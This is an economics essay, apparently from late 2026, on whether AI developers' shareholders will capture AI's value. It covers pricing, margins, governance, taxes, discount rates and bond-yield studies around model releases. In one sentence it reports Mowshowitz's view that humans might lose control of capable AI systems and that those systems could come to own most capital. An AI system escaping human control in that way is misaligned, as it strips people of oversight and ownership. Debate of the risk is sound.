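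AI developers charge by the token, a piece of text about three or four characters long, and their prices differed widely in July 2026. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026) compared list prices for a million tokens of output and estimated each model's gross margin.

| Model | Developer | Output price | Estimated gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | $4.25 | −65% |
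| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $6 | −17% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $6 | −17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | $12 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | $25 | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $30 | 77% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | $50 | 86% |

The margins are rough because they assume every model costs $7 per million output tokens to run. Rolfes explains that a computer must read through the whole model to produce each token, so a smaller model should cost less. The cheap models may therefore lose less money than the table suggests, or none, and the most expensive may earn less. Using list prices probably overstates Anthropic's margins as well, since PitchBook put the company's overall gross margin at about 44%.

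Rolfes argues that customers should care about the cost of a finished task, including the cost of failed attempts. In his example, an attempt costs 60 cents with Opus and 13 cents with Muse Spark, and each failure wastes $17 of an employee's time. If Opus succeeds 90% of the time and Muse Spark 75%, a finished task costs $2.56 with Opus and $5.83 with Muse Spark.

This explains why a business might pay six times as much per token, but the success rates are assumptions. Muse Spark would match Opus if it succeeded 87.6% of the time. Gemini already comes close, at $2.62 per task with an assumed success rate of 88%. Rolfes considers Google the most dangerous competitor because it has a strong model, makes its own chips and can subsidize low prices with advertising revenue. Meta can also afford to sell models at a loss if this helps its advertising business.

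### The case for a lasting advantage

Anthropic may be able to keep its profits without always having a much better model, because its customers would find it hard to switch. PitchBook puts Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, at 54% of the enterprise coding market, and notes that customers have built it into their systems for testing software and complying with regulations. Replacing it would still take work after a rival matched Anthropic's model on benchmarks, which may happen within a year.

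Khan gives more weight to Anthropic's research knowledge and lower costs, and thinks switching costs are only beginning to emerge. He argues that for more than two decades businesses have paid extra for the best software, and he expects Anthropic to build specialised products for law, finance and healthcare that will be harder to replace than a model alone. Anthropic's research also has economies of scale, because training a model costs the same whether a thousand or a million companies use it. The developer with the most revenue can therefore spend the most on the next model.

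High fixed costs limit the number of competitors but do not guarantee profits for those that remain. Once a developer has paid to train a model, any price above the cost of running it is better than no sale. Phalippou similarly distinguishes the difficulty of entering the industry from the ability to earn high profits once several rich competitors have entered.

Anthropic's customer base could support either side. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that about 11,900 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year provided 74% of revenue in the year to September 2026, an average of $2.2 million each. Their complicated systems make switching expensive, but they spend enough to justify hiring engineers who can make switching cheaper. Software that sends each task to the cheapest adequate model would weaken the advantage that PitchBook describes.

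### AI that improves AI

Self-improving AI could make past innovation a poor guide to how much of AI's value would reach shareholders. If two developers are six months apart and each doubles its models' abilities every year, the leader's models are about 1.4 times as capable as the other's. If AI research speeds up until abilities double every month, the same gap makes them 64 times as capable. The second developer might then be unable to compete, even though customers could have ignored its six-month lag before the speedup.

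Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core business plan is to achieve this feedback loop, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails. But rivals are pursuing the same loop, and the leader benefits only if it has enough computing power to use its methods and rivals cannot copy them. Many customers may also have no task that needs the better model. If the loop works for several developers at once, very capable AI could become very cheap.

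### Which layer keeps the profit

If developers do not keep the profit, their suppliers might. Suppose a developer earns $10 an hour from a rented server that costs $3 an hour to own and run. When servers are plentiful, their owners compete and the rent stays near $3. When servers are scarce, developers bid against each other and the rent rises towards $10. Users pay the same in both cases, but scarcity moves the profit from developers to the companies that own or make the servers.

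Something like this happened to Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, when it rented expensive computing at short notice. By Sacra's figures, its spending on computing and infrastructure rose from 48% of revenue to 58%. That spending includes research as well as the cost of serving customers.

Rolfes estimates that customers had claimed about 98% of the supply of fast memory for AI chips, and 95% of the capacity for assembling advanced chips. Electricity is scarce in some places. Phalippou cites research showing that local opposition blocked or delayed 45 American data-centre projects, worth about $68 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. A price war between developers might even help their suppliers, because cheaper AI increases demand for computing.

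Profits from a shortage usually attract investment that ends them, although new chip factories and power lines take years to build. Anthropic has computing commitments of about $900 billion, and if computing becomes cheap after it has agreed to high prices, its suppliers will keep collecting those prices for as long as Anthropic can pay.

### Chip profits and other companies' investment

Nvidia's large profits do not prove that shareholders can capture a great deal of AI's value, because most of its revenue comes from other companies that are investing in the hope of future AI sales. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 billion of chips and Nvidia makes a $60 billion profit on them. Nvidia records the whole profit immediately. If the cloud company spreads its cost over five years, it records an expense of only $20 billion in the first year. Together, the two companies report a $40 billion profit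 before any user has paid for anything, even though their combined cash has fallen by $40 billion.

An AI developer's accounts can understate the investment it depends on. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own capital spending was only $46 million a quarter, because other companies own most of the data centres it uses. If OpenAI's revenue disappoints, those companies may have paid Nvidia for chips that nobody rents.

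Chip sales can fall even while AI use keeps growing. Suppose the world has $100 billion of AI chips, a fifth of which wear out each year, and data-centre owners want 50% more capacity. They must buy $70 billion of chips, with $50 billion for growth and $20 billion for replacement. If they want only 10% more the following year, they need $15 billion for growth and $30 billion for replacement. Chip sales fall by 36%, to $45 billion, though the number of working chips is still rising. An analyst who treats the first year's profit as permanent will overvalue the chip maker, and this can create an earnings bubble.

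Nvidia's profits could still last if growth continues for many years or chips become obsolete faster. Spending by the final users of AI is the evidence that would justify those profits. Krugman recalls that the internet became as important as enthusiasts had hoped, but the companies that spent the most during the dot-com boom captured little of the eventual gain.

### Who decides what shareholders receive

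A company may earn enormous profits that its shareholders cannot demand. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic need not put investors first. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, can elect most of the board. The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees support them. Investors who bought shares in the IPO cannot control the board or the shareholder vote.

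OpenAI has a different structure with a similar effect. Its nonprofit parent holds 26% of the ordinary shares, as well as special shares that give it almost complete control over who sits on the board, according to CFi.CN's *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026). Outside control might make customers trust the company more, so it does not necessarily lower profits. But if the board gave up a tenth of all future profits for the public benefit, fundamental value would fall by a tenth.

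In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. Ignoring discounting, a $1 million investment with a 1% chance of returning 10,000 times as much would have an expected return of $100 million without such a cap and $1 million with it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, objected to removing the caps because most of the money OpenAI might make lies in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion.

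OpenAI also warned investors that it might never make a profit, and suggested they think of their investment as a kind of donation. It would be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world", according to NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly anything a human mind can. The warning protects the company legally, but it also raises a real problem, because a forecast of profits in dollars assumes that dollars will still buy what investors want.

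### Taxes, nationalisation and the Windfall Clause

Governments can change the capture share by law. If a country raised its tax on profits from 25% to 60%, owners would keep 40 cents of each dollar of profit instead of 75, and the value of their shares would fall by almost half. Nationalisation could cost them everything, or very little if the government paid a fair price. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists possible nationalisation among Anthropic's political risks. The US government has already used its power against Anthropic. After the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using them.

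Companies could also promise in advance to give away extreme profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed a contract under which a company would donate nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of any profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. In the paper's example, a company that earns $5 trillion when world output is $268 trillion owes $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

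The cost to shareholders today would be small if such profits were unlikely. The paper estimates an expected present cost of $649 million, at a discount rate of about 10%, for a company with a 1% chance of owing that sum every year from 2060. Discounting from 2060 to 2019 at exactly 10% gives about $1 billion, which does not change the argument.

At 2026 world output, Nvidia would have to donate only about $0.6 billion of its latest profit, but a company earning a fifth of world output would have to give up 34% of its profit. The clause would therefore most reduce the value of a share whose price depended mainly on a small chance of enormous profits. The paper concedes that taxation might be better and that companies might evade their promises. Its main argument for the clause is that companies could sign individually without waiting for new laws, and that the money could cross borders.

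### New companies and the end of humanity

Even if AI shareholders as a group became very rich, the shareholders of 2026 might not. New companies would take some of the business, and existing ones would issue new shares to pay for growth. Suppose total AI profits grow by 3% a year, but the fraction going to today's companies shrinks by 5% a year. At a discount rate of 10%, today's companies are worth about 8 times next year's cash flow, instead of 14 times if that fraction stayed constant. Trammell and Patel note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that young companies often grow by taking customers from older ones while their shares are still private. They estimate that 19% of American corporate capital is in private companies, up from 8% in 2000. A fund that holds every public share could miss much of the gain.

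AI could also destroy the companies that build it. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, Nolan reports. A 25% chance of extinction before the profits arrive would cut their expected value by a quarter. But it would do the same to other companies' distant profits, so it gives investors no reason to prefer those companies. A smaller disaster could hurt AI shareholders more than others, because the developer might have to pay for the damage. The prospectus says that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

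### If capital replaces labour

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel give the strongest reason to expect owners to do well. At present, without extra workers, each extra machine earns less than the last, and wages rise as machines accumulate. This has helped keep the share of income that goes to owners of capital in rich countries between 20% and 40%. If machines could do all the work, Trammell and Patel argue, that share would approach 100%.

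In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht replies that this is an extreme case. It requires either that people have no useful advantage in any task or that capital earns enough to keep growing faster than labour income forever. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes old machines obsolete. A $100 machine that earns $40 a year leaves its owner only $5 if next year's model reduces its resale value by $35. Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share could rise to 60% or 70% before levelling off. Even that would be an enormous gain for shareholders, so his argument weakens predictions of worthless labour more than it weakens the case for high valuations.

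A more basic objection is that the argument takes property rights for granted. Mowshowitz argues in *Dos Capital* that humans might not keep control of such capable machines, and that AI systems could come to own most of the capital. If people did keep democratic control, he expects they would redistribute extreme wealth. Trammell and Patel themselves call for high taxes on capital. If there were no wages to tax, a government that spent a third of national income would have to take about a third of capital's income.

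They worry that owners would move their investments to countries with lower taxes. Robot factories would not need to be near skilled workers, and fast growth would make it easy to shift capital by building new factories elsewhere. If investors earned 5% a year, a low-tax country would take around a decade to have twice as much capital as a high-tax country that started with the same amount, but it would take only a year if they earned 100%. High taxes would therefore require international agreement, and shareholders might keep more than voters wanted.

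But capital's share of income could approach 100% while the capture share of today's AI companies stayed near Nordhaus's 2.2%. Suppose that machines do all the work, that anyone can buy one for $20,000, and that investors require a return of 10%. Competition will push each machine's yearly earnings, after running costs and wear, down to about $2,000. The owners of machines then receive nearly all of the world's income, but a company that pays $20,000 for a machine gets something worth $20,000. Its shareholders earn more than the normal return only if it has something that competitors cannot buy or copy, such as a better model or a scarce connection to the power grid.

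## How faster growth changes the discount rate

Even if AI companies keep a good part of the gains, investors still have to decide what those future profits are worth today. The calculations so far mostly used a discount rate of 5% or 10%, however fast the economy was growing. But interest rates depend on how much richer people expect to become.

### Why people who expect to be rich save less

Suppose a nurse who spends $50,000 a year learns that she will be able to spend $500,000 a year from 2036. She now has little reason to save for 2036, when another $1,000 will hardly matter to her. She would rather spend more today, and might borrow to do it. Her borrowing alone will not change interest rates, but if everyone expects the same increase, many people will want to borrow and few will want to lend, so interest rates will rise until enough people are willing to lend.

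The Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, puts a number on this:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation), and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. ρ (rho) is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting. γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2.

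The rule follows from what a lender needs to break even. If consumption grows at rate g, a dollar next year is worth 1/[(1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ] as much to the lender as a dollar today. The lender must therefore get back (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ dollars for each dollar lent, or roughly 1 + ρ + γg when the rates are small.

The Ramsey rule assumes that everyone knows how fast the economy will grow. When they don't, economists use a stochastic discount factor, which is a weight on each possible future. The weight is higher where investors would be poorer and so value money more. In the simplest version, the weight on a future t years away is

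M = (C_t/C_0)^(−γ) / (1 + ρ)^t

where C₀ is consumption today and C_t is consumption in that future. The price of any asset is then the average of M times the payment, over all possible futures.

For example, suppose γ is 2, investors are not impatient, and two futures are equally likely. In one, AI makes investors three times as rich, and in the other they end up 20% poorer. The weights are 1/9 and 1/0.64, or about 0.11 and 1.56. A share that pays $100 only in the rich future is worth $5.56 today, while one that pays $100 only in the poor future is worth $78. A bond that pays $100 in both is worth the sum, about $84. An analyst who discounted both shares at the bond's interest rate would value them equally, because each has the same chance of paying the same amount.

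### What faster growth does to the value of a share

If an asset pays its owner 1% of the economy's output every year forever, its payout grows as fast as the economy. Its value is therefore C₁/(r − g), the same formula as for a growing company. If the population is constant, r = ρ + γg, so the value is C₁/(ρ + (γ − 1)g).

Suppose ρ is 1% and growth rises from 2% a year to 10%. If γ is 1, the interest rate rises from 3% to 11%. The payout grows eight percentage points faster, but the discount rate is also eight points higher, so the asset is worth 100 times its yearly payout at both growth rates. If γ is 2, the interest rate rises from 5% to 21%, and the asset's value falls from 33 times its yearly payout to 9 times. To keep its old price, the asset would need to pay about 3.7% of output instead of 1%.

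| γ | Interest rate at 2% growth | Interest rate at 10% growth | Value at 2% growth, in yearly payouts | Value at 10% growth, in yearly payouts | Rise in the asset's share of output needed to hold its price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.9% | 10.5% | 111 | 200 | None |
| 1 | 3% | 11% | 100 | 100 | None |
| 2 | 5% | 21% | 33 | 9 | 3.7 times |
| 3 | 7% | 31% | 20 | 5 | 4.2 times |

The price would change as soon as people expected faster growth. If γ is 2 and everyone learns today that growth will rise to 10% in ten years, the asset's value immediately falls to about 16 times next year's payout, less than half its previous value.

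This also changes how to interpret the present values in the earlier table of economic estimates. If γ is 1 and ρ is 1%, all future world output is worth 100 times current output, or about $12,400 trillion, whether the economy grows by 2% a year or by 30%. People would be far better off in the faster-growing world, but they would give up no more of today's goods for a fixed share of its output, because they would be so much richer by the time they received it.

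Large growth alone therefore does not justify high share prices, but a rise in the fraction of output that goes to shareholders can. Such a rise is quite possible for AI companies, which now pay their owners a tiny fraction of world output and could pay 10 or 50 times that fraction. It is much harder for owners of capital as a group, who already receive between 20% and 40% of income in rich countries. A fraction that starts above 27% cannot rise 3.7-fold, because it would then exceed total income.

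The conclusion depends on γ being at least 1, and economists disagree about that. In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that technology share prices can't show when investors expect AI to arrive, partly because faster growth might lower those prices. They state the condition on γ backwards, but their argument does not depend on it. According to their later academic paper, macroeconomists often assume that γ is above 1, while specialists in asset prices typically assume it is below 1. One study of mortgage borrowers implies a γ of about 10. Under the simple rule, that would mean a real interest rate of 21% in an economy growing by 2%, which is far too high. The AI bubble model of Hirano, Kishi and Toda needs a γ below 1, and in that range faster growth raises share values even without a bubble.

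### Uncertainty and extinction

Transformative AI would probably make the future harder to predict as well as richer. Uncertainty lowers the interest rate, because people save more when they might end up poor. If growth varies around its average in the usual bell-shaped way, the Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + γg − ½γ² × (variance of growth)

Suppose γ is 2, and AI raises expected growth from 2% to 3%. On its own, this would raise the interest rate by two percentage points. But suppose AI also raises the standard deviation of growth (how far growth typically is from its average) from 2% to 10%. The last term then grows from 0.08 to 2 percentage points and cancels almost all of the rise. So investors could expect AI to have large effects on growth without any visible change in interest rates.

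Fear of extinction works in the other direction, because people have less reason to save if they think nobody may be around to spend a bond's final payment. In the formula, a 1% yearly chance of extinction has the same effect as an extra 1% of impatience. It raises the interest rate by one percentage point and, when γ is 1, halves the value of the asset in our example from 100 times its payout to 50. If γ is 2 and the economy is growing by 10% a year, the same risk reduces the value only from 9.1 times the payout to 8.3, because investors already give distant payments little weight.

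A disaster that people survive has the opposite effect on bonds. After a war or a depression, survivors badly need money, so fear of such a disaster makes safe bonds more attractive and lowers their yields.

### Whether low interest rates rule out transformative AI

If both a boom and extinction would raise interest rates, low rates look like evidence that investors expect neither. Chow and colleagues made this argument in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, when real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within 30 to 50 years or financial markets were badly wrong about it.

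Chow, Halperin and Mazlish developed the argument into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They define a successful transformation as growth above 30% a year. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, 30% growth implies a real interest rate of 31%. At that rate, a promise of $100 in ten years is worth less than $7 today, compared with $61 at 5%. The actual ten-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022.

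The argument needs evidence that expected growth affects interest rates, and earlier studies had found a weak or even negative link. Chow and colleagues thought those studies had measured real rates badly because they estimated expected inflation from past inflation. They instead used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, and a survey of professional forecasters that covers 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, with an average of 0.53.

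The link between expected growth and interest rates was weak, since changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. But even if rates rise by 0.53 percentage points for each point of expected growth, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% would cause an obvious increase in rates of about 15 points.

The 0.53 figure is also an estimate of γ, and because it is below 1, it complicates the analysis of share prices. If γ were 0.53, the asset in our example would be worth more than 1,600 times its payout at 2% growth and would have no finite value at 10%. Real assets do not trade at such prices, so either investors require a large extra return for risk or the estimate is too low. An underestimate is probably at least part of the explanation, because random errors in measuring expected growth push such estimates towards zero.

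The evidence relevant to extinction risk comes from studies of individuals' life expectancy. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who found out early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they may not see, but they do not show how a whole economy would respond to a shared risk.

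Critics can accept all of this and still doubt that interest rates would rise. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues discuss work by Philip Trammell on why this matters. If growth means ten times as many of the same meals and cars, extra money soon matters less to people. If it means new products, such as a drug that adds 20 healthy years, people might want more money as much as ever even after becoming richer. They would then keep saving, and interest rates might not change. The same could happen if people care mostly about being richer than their neighbours, because growth that enriches everyone equally would leave them no more satisfied.

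The average growth rate may also be the wrong one to use. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which AI enriches owners of risky assets but not holders of safe bonds. In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. If Maresca is right, low rates are almost no evidence about when AI will arrive. They would not help shareholders either, because the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. If payouts grow by 11% a year, shares are worth only 11 times their annual payouts at a discount rate of 20%.

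The argument also relies on investors to correct mispriced interest rates. Somebody who foresees a boom can bet on higher rates by shorting long-term bonds, and will profit once other investors agree. Investors have less reason to bet on extinction. A reader commenting on Chow and colleagues' post pointed out that no trader gets paid for working out whether the chance of doom is 1% or 10%. Low rates are therefore better evidence about expected growth than about expected extinction.

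### Bond yields around AI model releases

Interest rates depend on so many things that it is hard to isolate AI's effect on their level. An alternative is to look at how rates change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for US government bonds. Its July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

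They measured the change in yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it, then repeated this with 15 days on either side. The wide windows allow for leaks, since some outsiders try new models before the public does. Average yields fell by more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release and lasted for about six weeks afterwards. Yields on inflation-linked and corporate bonds moved in much the same way.

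To check whether this was a coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates within each year 5,000 times and measured the changes around those dates. With the 15-day windows, and after a correction for testing many bonds at once, chance alone would produce such a large change about 4% of the time. With the 30-day windows, it would do so 13% of the time, which most researchers would not count as significant. A second test, which uses fewer releases but makes weaker assumptions about their timing, gave 8% and 15%.

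The result is stronger for releases that made general AI seem closer. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the 30 release dates using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The forecast date for general AI moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17, and chance alone would produce such a fall only 0.7% of the time with the shorter windows and 4% with the longer ones. The changes around the other 13 were small and not statistically significant.

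Oddly, good news lowered yields but bad news did not raise them, perhaps because the "bad" news was not really bad. On another Metaculus question, the probability that AI would match human intelligence before 2040 rose slightly, on average, even around the 13 disappointing releases.

These results deserve some caution. Sixteen of the 30 releases came in 2025, and each of the longer windows covers 61 trading days, so an average trading day that year fell inside about four windows. Any attempt to separate the overlapping effects statistically must assume that each release has a similar effect and that the effects add up. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank also moved bond yields sharply, a few days before the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The pattern remains when Andrews and Farboodi leave out any single date, but it loses statistical significance when they leave out certain pairs or groups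 of three.

Two other studies found falls over much shorter periods. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, looked at the three days around each of 26 releases. They used four estimates of the neutral rate, the real short-term interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Across all 26 windows, the estimates fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points, although the neutral rate rose by about one percentage point between 2020 and 2025. PIMCO counted 43 release days since January 2023 and found a total fall of about 100 basis points in a similar long-term rate. PIMCO manages bond funds, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that AI is good for bonds. The three studies also share many dates, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

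In the 2025 version of the paper, Andrews and Farboodi examined only the releases of 2023 and 2024. They interpreted the falling yields as a sign that investors expected less growth, saw a lower chance of extreme outcomes, or both. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a Marginal Revolution post about the paper, answered its title question with "No". The 2026 version adds a year of releases, separates good news from bad, allows for overlapping windows, and takes other explanations more seriously. It concludes that investors may well believe in transformative AI, because news about it moves the prices of bonds that have no direct connection with AI companies.

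### Why good news might lower yields

In the simplest model, lower yields mean lower expected growth. If γ is 2, the average release reduced investors' expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. Over 30 releases this comes to about 1.5 points, which would be most of the growth that people in rich countries normally expect. It is hard to believe that investors became that pessimistic while AI was improving faster than forecasters had predicted.

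In the same model, the whole fall could instead come from investors seeing a lower chance of an extreme future, either extinction or an abundance so great that money stops mattering. Their estimate of the yearly probability would have to drop by 0.098 percentage points per release, or 2.9 points in total. Since a probability cannot fall below zero, their starting estimate would have been at least 2.9% a year. That implies a chance of about 59% over thirty years, which few bond traders can have believed in November 2022.

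Andrews and Farboodi also have direct evidence that a change in the probability of an extreme future cannot fully explain the rise in bond prices. Such a future would make ordinary bonds and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so if only its probability had changed, the prices of both would have risen by the same proportion. Long-term ordinary bonds rose by more, which suggests that investors also expected less inflation.

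Precautionary saving is a more plausible explanation. An office worker who sees a new model do her job may save more, even if she expects the economy to boom. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that uncertainty about total consumption had increased, but this does not rule out greater uncertainty about who will get the gains. Maresca's model depends on the distinction between these two kinds of uncertainty, and PIMCO favours a similar explanation. The economist Ricardo Caballero offers a more optimistic version, in which AI enriches people who are already wealthy and they save much of what they gain, which pushes interest rates down. In a related model by Andrew Chen, investors buy AI shares partly as insurance against losing their incomes to AI.

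In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) propose an explanation based on the government's finances. When productivity rises, the US government collects more tax, but its spending hardly changes. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower for ten years, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth would have the opposite effect, making it easier for the government to pay its debts.

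Kung, Lustig and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, even if real interest rates rose one for one with growth. They give two figures for the resulting fall in yields, about 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another. Using the lower figure, the 9-basis-point fall they report around the average release would require only about 0.013 percentage points of extra growth. So the fiscal explanation, unlike the simplest model, requires only small changes in investors' expectations, in the direction one would predict from good news.

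This explanation also has some difficulties. If investors had become less worried about a US default, the price of insurance against one should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that price. Lower expected inflation would reduce the yields of ordinary bonds, but it cannot explain why the yields of inflation-linked bonds fell too. The windfall might also never reach bondholders. Kung, Lustig and Paron point out that Congress used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years by cutting taxes in 2001 and 2003. And if AI moves income from wages to profits, as it might, a government that relies heavily on taxing wages would gain less than they calculate.

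### Open and closed models

Almost all the dates used in these studies are releases of closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) added open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases between late 2022 and 2025. Long-term yields fell by roughly 10 basis points in the 15 trading days on either side of a typical closed release, and rose by about the same amount around a typical open release. Across all releases, the average change was close to zero.

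The technology alone does not easily explain this difference, since open and closed models work in similar ways. The fiscal explanation would need a reason why open models make the US government less creditworthy. Differences in who gains from AI explain it better. When anyone can run a model, competition passes the benefits to users, many of whom can expect to become richer and save less. The owners of a closed model may keep more of the gain and save it. Investors may also expect companies to borrow more to build their own systems around open models.

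It is too early to put much weight on this. Björkegren is more confident about the difference between the two groups than about the rise around open releases, which in some of his tests was hard to distinguish from the general trend. He found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the forecast date for general AI closer and those that pushed it back, although that split gave Andrews and Farboodi their clearest result. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, most of them open-weight, they still found that yields fell after good news, but with less statistical significance.

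### Interest rates in late 2026

Real interest rates were no longer low by late 2026. The yield on ten-year inflation-linked US government bonds was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026) reported 2.95% a few days later. Real yields were thus about 1.3 percentage points higher than at the end of 2022, shortly before Chow and colleagues published their first post.

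Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, showed in September that most of the increase in ten-year yields since February came from real rates rather than expected inflation. The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models of the year's rise, and in all three, higher expected short-term rates accounted for much of it (EconoTimes, *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise*, 2026).

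AI may be responsible for part of this even if nobody expects to become much richer. Reuters columnist Mike Dolan cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will invest $7.6 trillion in AI over five years. These companies compete with other borrowers for savings, which raises interest rates. Dolan accepts that an oil shock also played a part. Policymakers at the US Federal Reserve disagree about whether AI will raise or lower rates. Michael Barr has raised his estimate of the long-run interest rate because of higher productivity, while the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, thinks AI will hold down inflation and so allow lower rates.

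Christensen and Rudebusch tried but failed to explain the earlier part of the rise, up to September 2025. News about government borrowing accounted for about a fifth of it, and rates fell on balance around both AI releases and Federal Reserve meetings. Investors also learn about AI on other days, such as from company accounts and spending plans, so the study does not rule out an upward effect from AI. But it does make it hard to attribute the higher rates to a growing belief in transformative AI.

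Even if investors' growth expectations caused the entire 1.3-point rise since 2022, expected annual growth would have increased by 0.65 points if γ is 2, 1.3 points if it is 1, and about 2.5 points if it is 0.53. The largest of these increases is still closer to the 4% to 5% growth that Moll and Imas consider reasonable than to explosive growth.

Interest rates are a much weaker guide to small probabilities of explosive growth. Let ρ be 1% and γ be 1, and suppose everyone is certain of 2% growth for the next ten years. The ten-year real rate is then 3%, about what it was in December 2026. Suppose instead that growth will jump to 30% after five years. If investors are certain of this, the ten-year rate is about 16%. If they give it a 20% chance, the rate is only 4.6%, and if they give it a 10% chance, 3.75%. The effect is small because a safe bond's price depends mainly on the futures in which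 people still need the money, and a future with explosive growth adds almost nothing to the price.

A 10% chance of explosive growth within five years would therefore add only three quarters of a percentage point to the ten-year rate. That is less than the unexplained rise in the neutral rate since 2020, and a little more uncertainty about who will benefit could offset it. The yields of December 2026 are good evidence that most investors were not confidently expecting explosive growth within the decade. We cannot infer from them whether investors thought the chance was 1% or 10%, and they provide little evidence about the 2040s.

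Higher rates, whatever their cause, make AI companies less valuable unless expected profits have risen too. In the earlier illustrative model of Anthropic, adding one percentage point to the cost of capital reduced the company's value by about $260 billion.

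## How a small chance of transformation can support a high price

We cannot infer from bond yields whether investors put the chance of explosive growth at 1% or 10%, but that difference could account for most of the price of AI shares. A government bond pays the same amount whether or not AI transforms the economy, while a share in the company that supplies the transformation might be worth a hundred times as much if it happens. That one unlikely outcome can therefore contribute more to the share's value than all the others combined.

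### Probability, payoff and weight

The value of a share is a sum over possible futures:

V = p₁ × X₁ × m₁ + p₂ × X₂ × m₂ + …

Here p is the probability of a future, and X is the share's value in that future, discounted for the wait. The weight m is the part of the stochastic discount factor that depends on how rich investors would be, scaled to equal 1 in an ordinary future.

Suppose a company is worth $50 trillion if transformation comes and $0.5 trillion otherwise, and both futures have a weight of 1. If p is the probability of transformation, the company's value is 50p + 0.5(1 − p) trillion dollars. When p is about 2%, this equals $1.5 trillion, the valuation at which Anthropic sold its shares. About two thirds of that price would come from the possibility of transformation, even though every buyer expects it not to happen.

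The 2% is an implied probability, meaning the probability that would make the price fair. It depends heavily on the payoff.

| Value if transformation comes | Implied probability at a price of $1.5 trillion | Implied probability at a price of $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | 22% | 56% |
| $10 trillion | 11% | 26% |
| $20 trillion | 5.1% | 13% |
| $50 trillion | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| $100 trillion | 1.0% | 2.5% |
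| $500 trillion | 0.2% | 0.5% |

When the payoff is large, doubling it roughly halves the implied probability. The implied probability also falls if the company would be worth more without a transformation. If it would be worth $1 trillion instead of $0.5 trillion, a payoff of $50 trillion implies a probability of only 1%.

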